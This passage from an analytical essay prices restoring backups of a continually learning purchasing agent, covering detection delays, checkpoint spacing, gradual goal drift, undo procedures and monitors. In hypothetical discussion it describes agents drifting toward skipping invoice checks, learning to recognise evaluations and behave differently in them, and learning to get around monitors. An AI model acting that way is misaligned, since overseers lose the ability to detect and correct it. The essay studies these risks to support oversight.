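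The part of the price that comes from open commitments, by contrast, levels off as the backup ages. The agent makes 300 commitments in 60 days but keeps most of them within that time. If commitments close at a constant rate, a share e<sup>−*s*/*T*</sup> of those made *s* days ago is still open. Summing over the lost period gives *m* · *T* · (1 − e<sup>−*a*/*T*</sup>), or about 95 open commitments. The number never exceeds *m* · *T* = 100, so this part of the price never exceeds $3,000.

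| Lost period | Relearning | Open commitments | Price of restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $25 | $1,180 | $1,205 |
| 60 days | $900 | $2,850 | $3,750 |
| 180 days | $8,100 | $3,000 | $11,100 |

When the lost period is short, nearly all of the price comes from commitments. Each extra day lost adds about $150 at the start and only $37 in the eighth week, then adds more again as relearning becomes the main expense.

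### How long restoring still pays

Suppose the company could fix the current version in place for $6,000, including finding the bad habit, removing whatever the agent derived from it, and testing the result. Restoring would then be cheaper when the lost period is no longer than about 110 days. This limit depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Limit |
|---|---|
| None | 110 days |
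| *g* doubles to $4 | 78 days |
| *r* falls to 1 | 56 days |
| The agent makes 15 commitments a day | 21 days |
| The agent can never regain 5% of the lost learning, and the company misses it for a year | 62 days |
| One repair in three fails and the company has to repeat it | 155 days |
| Fixing in place costs $3,000 plus $50 for each day of the lost period | 200 days |

The limit depends only on the ratio of *g* to *r*, so it is the same for an agent that both learns and relearns twice as fast. The commitments have the strongest effect. At 15 commitments a day, settling the open ones can cost up to $9,000, more than the whole repair, so the company should restore only when it finds the fault within about three weeks.

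The last two rows show why the price of a repair matters as much as the price of restoring. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) measured the work of repairing an agent whose stored memories contain errors. A targeted repair repeated 12.3% of the earlier work and took 5.7 language-model calls on average. A broader one repeated 75.5% and took 24 calls, but the errors returned less often. A repair that takes less work is therefore more likely to need repeating. Because the agent keeps building on the fault, repairs also tend to take more work over time, so restoring stays worthwhile for longer.

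The formula also leaves out old abilities that a restore brings back, which would lower the price.

### Detection delay, backup spacing and age

The lost period is the time between the last clean backup and the fault, plus the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) calculates this loss for supercomputers, where a flipped bit can corrupt a result without stopping the program. The average time lost per error is half the interval between checkpoints, plus the average detection delay, plus the time needed to restart, regardless of how long the program has been running.

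The same is true of the purchasing agent as long as *g* and *m* stay constant. Restoring after a lost period of three days costs about $420, whether the agent has been learning for a month or for three years. The agent's age matters only if it changes the rates, for example if the company trusts an experienced agent with more orders, so it makes more commitments.

Aupy and colleagues also proved that the best interval between checkpoints does not depend on the detection delay. It is approximately

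√(2*C*μ)

where *C* is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and μ is the average time between errors. The system pays for the delay at every error, however often it saves. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, reach the same formula for errors found quickly. For errors found slowly, they recommend an interval slightly longer than the delay. But their calculation counts the delay in whole intervals and rounds down, so a delay just short of one interval counts as zero. In reality the system still loses that time, so the result of Aupy and colleagues is more convincing.

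Frequent backups therefore help the company most against faults that it finds quickly. Moving from weekly to nightly backups shortens the average lost period by three days, which saves about $390 if the company finds a fault after one day but only about $110 if the company finds it after 60 days.

The company must also keep backups long enough to still have a clean one when it finds a fault. Aupy and colleagues calculate the risk that it won't. If detection delays average 60 days and follow their exponential distribution, a company that keeps five nightly backups has about a 94% chance of finding a fault too late. The chance is 62% with 30 backups and 5% with 180. It is cheaper to keep every nightly backup for a month and one backup per month for a year, which takes 42 copies instead of 365. Restoring a monthly copy loses about 15 more days on average, which adds about $590 to the price at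 60 days.

The company also has to work out when the fault began. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) does this for agents that go wrong during a long task. A language model proposes a range of checkpoints. The latest must come before the decision that led to the failure, and the earliest should go no further back than is useful. The model then picks one, excluding known dead ends and considering how often the agent has already returned to each checkpoint. The purchasing company can choose a somewhat older backup to be safe, because going back ten days further than necessary adds about $380 at 60 days. That is far less than it costs to restore a second time because the first backup already had the fault.

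### How long faults stay hidden

OpenAI noticed the flattering GPT-4o update in about three days, well within all of the limits above. In spring 2026, Anthropic reversed three changes to its coding agent Claude Code and related products after 34, 15 and 4 days, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The changes were to settings, code and instructions, and the model's weights stayed the same.

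- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. Users soon complained, but Anthropic kept the setting until 7 April, so most of the 34 days was the time it took to decide.
- On 26 March a bug began to delete the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. It had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.
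- On 16 April Anthropic told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, and at first Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar, earlier case from August 2025, in which a bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Two more bugs followed within three weeks, and users' reports were contradictory. The purchasing agent's habit also affects a small share of cases, since it concerns one supplier.

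Some faults take months to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI saw the increase but was not especially alarmed. It found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when such words had become even more common. A reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" style favoured answers that mentioned creatures. That style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Mentions of creatures had also spread to answers outside the style, probably in part because OpenAI reused its models' answers as training examples.

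OpenAI retired the style and removed the reward in March 2026, about four months after it first saw the pattern. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. Returning to a model from before November would have discarded several generations of improvements to remove a harmless verbal quirk. A harmful fault could spread in the same way.

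### Slow changes in goals

Slower changes are harder to catch. Suppose the purchasing agent gradually passes a larger share of invoices unchecked, and the company's tests can detect a difference of 5 percentage points. If the share grows by 0.1 points a day, the tests detect the change after 50 days. At 0.05 points a day it takes 100 days, and at 0.025 points it takes 200, which is beyond the 110-day limit. The fault also has no clear starting day. A backup from halfway through the period still has half of the change, so the company has to go back to the beginning to remove all of it.

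Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how an agent could drift like this without anyone intending it. Users sometimes object when an AI system refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason. A system that learns from user satisfaction may gradually refuse less, until the safety tests it passed before release no longer reflect how it behaves. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step is plausible.

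Goals could change in a similar way. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses what Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, the purchasing agent might start with separate aims of paying on time and keeping good relations with suppliers, then combine them into the aim of avoiding friction with suppliers. It would then try to avoid checking invoices. The agent could save this conclusion in its memory, and copies that share the memory would adopt it.

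Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their goals from modification, but an agent whose goal shifts through many ordinary lessons never sees a proposed change that it could reject. *Levels of AI self-improvement* argues that an AI system's goals are more likely to stay stable under slow, low-level improvement than under large, rapid changes. That may be true of each step, but backups work better against large changes. A large change that goes wrong probably shows within days, when restoring an earlier version would lose little of what the agent has learned. Small changes can add up to the same damage, and the company would notice only if it compared the agent with a much earlier version.

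### When learning levels off

The formula assumes that every day of learning adds the same value, however long the agent has been working. Many agents probably learn a great deal at first and less later, as the game-playing agents did in the measurements described earlier. Suppose instead that an agent of age *t* days has gained a daily value of

*V* · (1 − e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>)

where *V* = $200 is the most it can gain and τ = 100 days sets how quickly it gets there. At the start it still gains $2 per day, as before. If the company made the backup at age *b*, relearning then costs

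(*V*τ / *r*) · e<sup>−*b*/τ</sup> · (1 − (1 + *a*/τ) · e<sup>−*a*/τ</sup>)

For a young agent and a short lost period, this is almost the same as *g* · *a*² / (2*r*). For an older agent it is much smaller, because the agent learned little in the lost period.

| How the agent learns | Price after 60 days | Price after 180 days | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily | $3,750 | $11,100 | 110 days |
| Levelling off, backup made at age 30 days | $3,300 | $4,990 | 306 days |
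| Levelling off, backup made at age 365 days | $2,870 | $3,070 | None |

In the last row the price never reaches $6,000, so restoring is always cheaper than the repair. An agent that has stopped improving therefore becomes cheaper to restore as it ages, and commitments make up nearly all of the remaining price.

Some memory-based agents may gain almost nothing from their memories. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods by which an agent writes lessons from past tasks into a text memory. They used GPT-5-mini, a newer model than the methods' inventors had used. On WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks, the agent solved 54.8% without memory. One method raised that rate by 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance with three runs, and the other lowered it by 0.7 points.

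These tasks usually run roughly from easy to hard. When Ye and colleagues shuffled them, the agents did worse with memory than without. In one shuffled order, the two memory methods scored 49.1% and 49.8%, and restoring the empty memory would have raised the score by about five points. This was partly because the agents saved advice they could not use, such as recommending a programming interface when they only had a web browser. Clearer instructions and feedback recovered 31% of the loss.

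These results suggest that *g* may be close to zero, or negative, for agents that mostly learn general methods. They are weaker evidence about the purchasing agent, whose memory holds facts available nowhere else, such as a clerk's habits.

Restoring an agent can also lose valuable knowledge when its performance has stayed level. An agent that tracks prices may do its job equally well in its first and third years because new prices replace old ones. If each day's facts are worth $2 a day and last 90 days on average, a restore that loses 60 days of learning reduces the value of the agent's work by $88 a day, and one that loses 180 days reduces it by $156. If the facts never went out of date, the losses would be $120 and $360 a day. The company should therefore ask how much of the agent's current knowledge dates from the lost period, as well as whether the agent has improved.

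### The usual argument for backups

The usual argument rests on the condition given earlier for trying a risky change, *pG* > (1 − *p*)(*H* + *R*). This condition is easiest to meet when the harm before detection, *H*, and the loss from restoring, *R*, are small, but both grow the longer detection takes.

Suppose a successful change is worth $20,000 and a failed one does $50 of harm a day until the company notices. The company then either restores a backup or pays $6,000 to fix the agent in place, whichever is cheaper. Without a backup, it can only fix the agent in place.

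| Company finds the fault after | Chance of success needed with a backup | Chance of success needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% | 24% |
| 60 days | 25% | 31% |
| 180 days | 43% | 43% |

When the company finds faults within days, the backup lets it try changes that will probably fail. At 60 days the backup still helps a little, and beyond the limit it makes no difference. Its only drawback is the cost of storage, so there is still a case for making backups, but they no longer justify bold changes when the company is slow to find faults.

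The argument also assumes that someone tries one change at a time, as in the experiment in which a model edited its own weights. The purchasing agent changes every evening, and restoring a backup removes all the changes made since. Undoing only the bad change would avoid this, but that is hard to do reliably.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a language model can write a correct undo procedure for its own changes. In 600 tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b changed the software around an agent, such as its settings, tools and files, and described how to reverse each change. Of the 478 changes that achieved their purpose, 197 (41%) failed the undo test. The test started from many different states of the software, since the agent may have changed by the time someone needs the undo procedure. Undoing a change can also require a record of the old value. Setting a time limit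 back from 60 seconds to 30, for instance, requires a record that it used to be 30.

In 143 of the 197 cases, the available undo commands could not make the needed repair, such as putting a series of filters back in the right order. With more commands, the model repaired 142 of these. The results are encouraging for text, settings and code, provided the developer builds the undo commands in advance. The study did not cover weights or effects on the outside world. A complete backup doesn't need these commands because it holds all the old values, but restoring it also reverts everything else.

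### Bounded and unbounded updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes between bounded updates, which can move an agent only a limited distance from the version its developer tested, and unbounded updates, which can move it any distance. It also distinguishes updates that people can read, such as notes, from those they can't, such as most changes to weights. The essay favours bounded, readable updates and expresses the hope that companies will not release agents with unbounded ones to the public.

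Because staff can read the updates, they can search the notes for the harmful rule, which shortens the detection delay, and remove it without discarding anything else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

Backups are most useful for the agents that are hardest to repair. If readable notes cut the repair price from $6,000 to $1,000, restoring is cheaper than repairing only for lost periods of up to 8 days. If the habit is in the weights and a repair costs $20,000, restoring is cheaper for up to about 260 days. In that case, though, the company may have to pay close to $20,000 to remove a single fault.

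The essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who gives the main argument against relying on notes. He believes that language models cannot do open-ended learning, which means inventing new fields of knowledge, and then further fields that build on them, without human help. If they can, he thinks their weights would have to change continually, because a model could not work with centuries of unfamiliar ideas held only in the text it reads. The essay accepts that the hardest research may need unbounded weight updates but expects notes to be enough for most work.

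Both may be right, since they describe different jobs. The purchasing agent learns prices, habits and rules, which fit in notes. An agent that builds each discovery on the last would probably learn faster over time, so *g* would rise with age. In the example, doubling *g* lowers the limit from 110 to 78 days, and doubling *g* again lowers it to 56. The price of restoring would rise fastest for such an agent, and its changes would also be the hardest to repair.

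Setting a bound is also hard. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring deployed systems to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and testing them again if they move too far. Distance between the weights is a poor measure, because a tiny edit can greatly change a model's abilities. A bound on behaviour would be more useful, but it would cover only the behaviour that someone tests.

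Notes have risks too. The essay warns that an agent that stores its learning in text files can copy its acquired character to other agents more easily than one that stores it in its weights. Notes and weights can also make each other's faults worse. Willison (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, users' stored memories sometimes made the GPT-4o update more flattering, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

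Lessons could also be checked before the agent learns them. The essay suggests that a separate monitor could approve each output first, and the agent would not update on outputs that the monitor rejects. Like the check on the delayed copy described earlier, this keeps out the faults that the monitor recognises. The essay also predicts that companies will keep unbounded agents mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots of them. Aupy and colleagues show that, for computers, a checkpoint is always safe to return to if a check comes immediately before it, but an agent's checkpoint would be safe only from the faults that the tests can find.

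### Old backups as a standard for comparison

A backup that is too old to restore can still show how far the agent has moved. If the purchasing agent drifts by 0.05 points a day, the difference from last night's version is too small to notice, but the difference from a version saved 200 days ago is 10 points. Bounding drift also requires a saved copy of the tested version to measure from. OpenAI found the increase in mentions of goblins by comparing answers from before and after a launch.

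The comparison works best if both versions receive the same documents, so that the older one does not fail just because it lacks recent prices. The company should use copies that do not learn from the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system that keeps learning may learn to recognise evaluations and behave more carefully in them. The company should therefore use past invoices in their normal format, with an error added to some.

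Chance differences can hide a real change. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the best and worst of three runs by the same agent differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with one of the memory methods, on one set of 180 tasks. If both versions solve about 55% of independent tasks, the company needs roughly 800 tasks per version for a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors. It needs fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks and mostly succeed and fail on the same ones.

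Old backups can also stop working when the services around them change. The company can prepare for this by saving the earlier version's answers to a fixed set of tasks while that version still runs. But saved answers cover only the tasks that someone thought to include. Nobody tested the purchasing agent with duplicate invoices until the accountant found one, and the company would need a working copy of the day-30 version to see how it would have handled them.

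An old version could also review the current one's decisions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends that a trusted monitor keep fixed weights and have little access to the memories of the agent it watches. The agent should not learn from the monitor's scores, or it will learn to get around the monitor. A backup already has fixed weights, but it would flag many harmless differences, such as orders at new prices, which staff would have to sort through.

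Even a monthly comparison would have helped the purchasing company. On day 60, the day-30 version would still have checked the trusted supplier's invoices, while the current version would have passed them without checking. If the sample had included that supplier, the company could have stopped the unchecked payments a month earlier and restored the backup for about $2,560 instead of $3,750, losing 30 days instead of 60.
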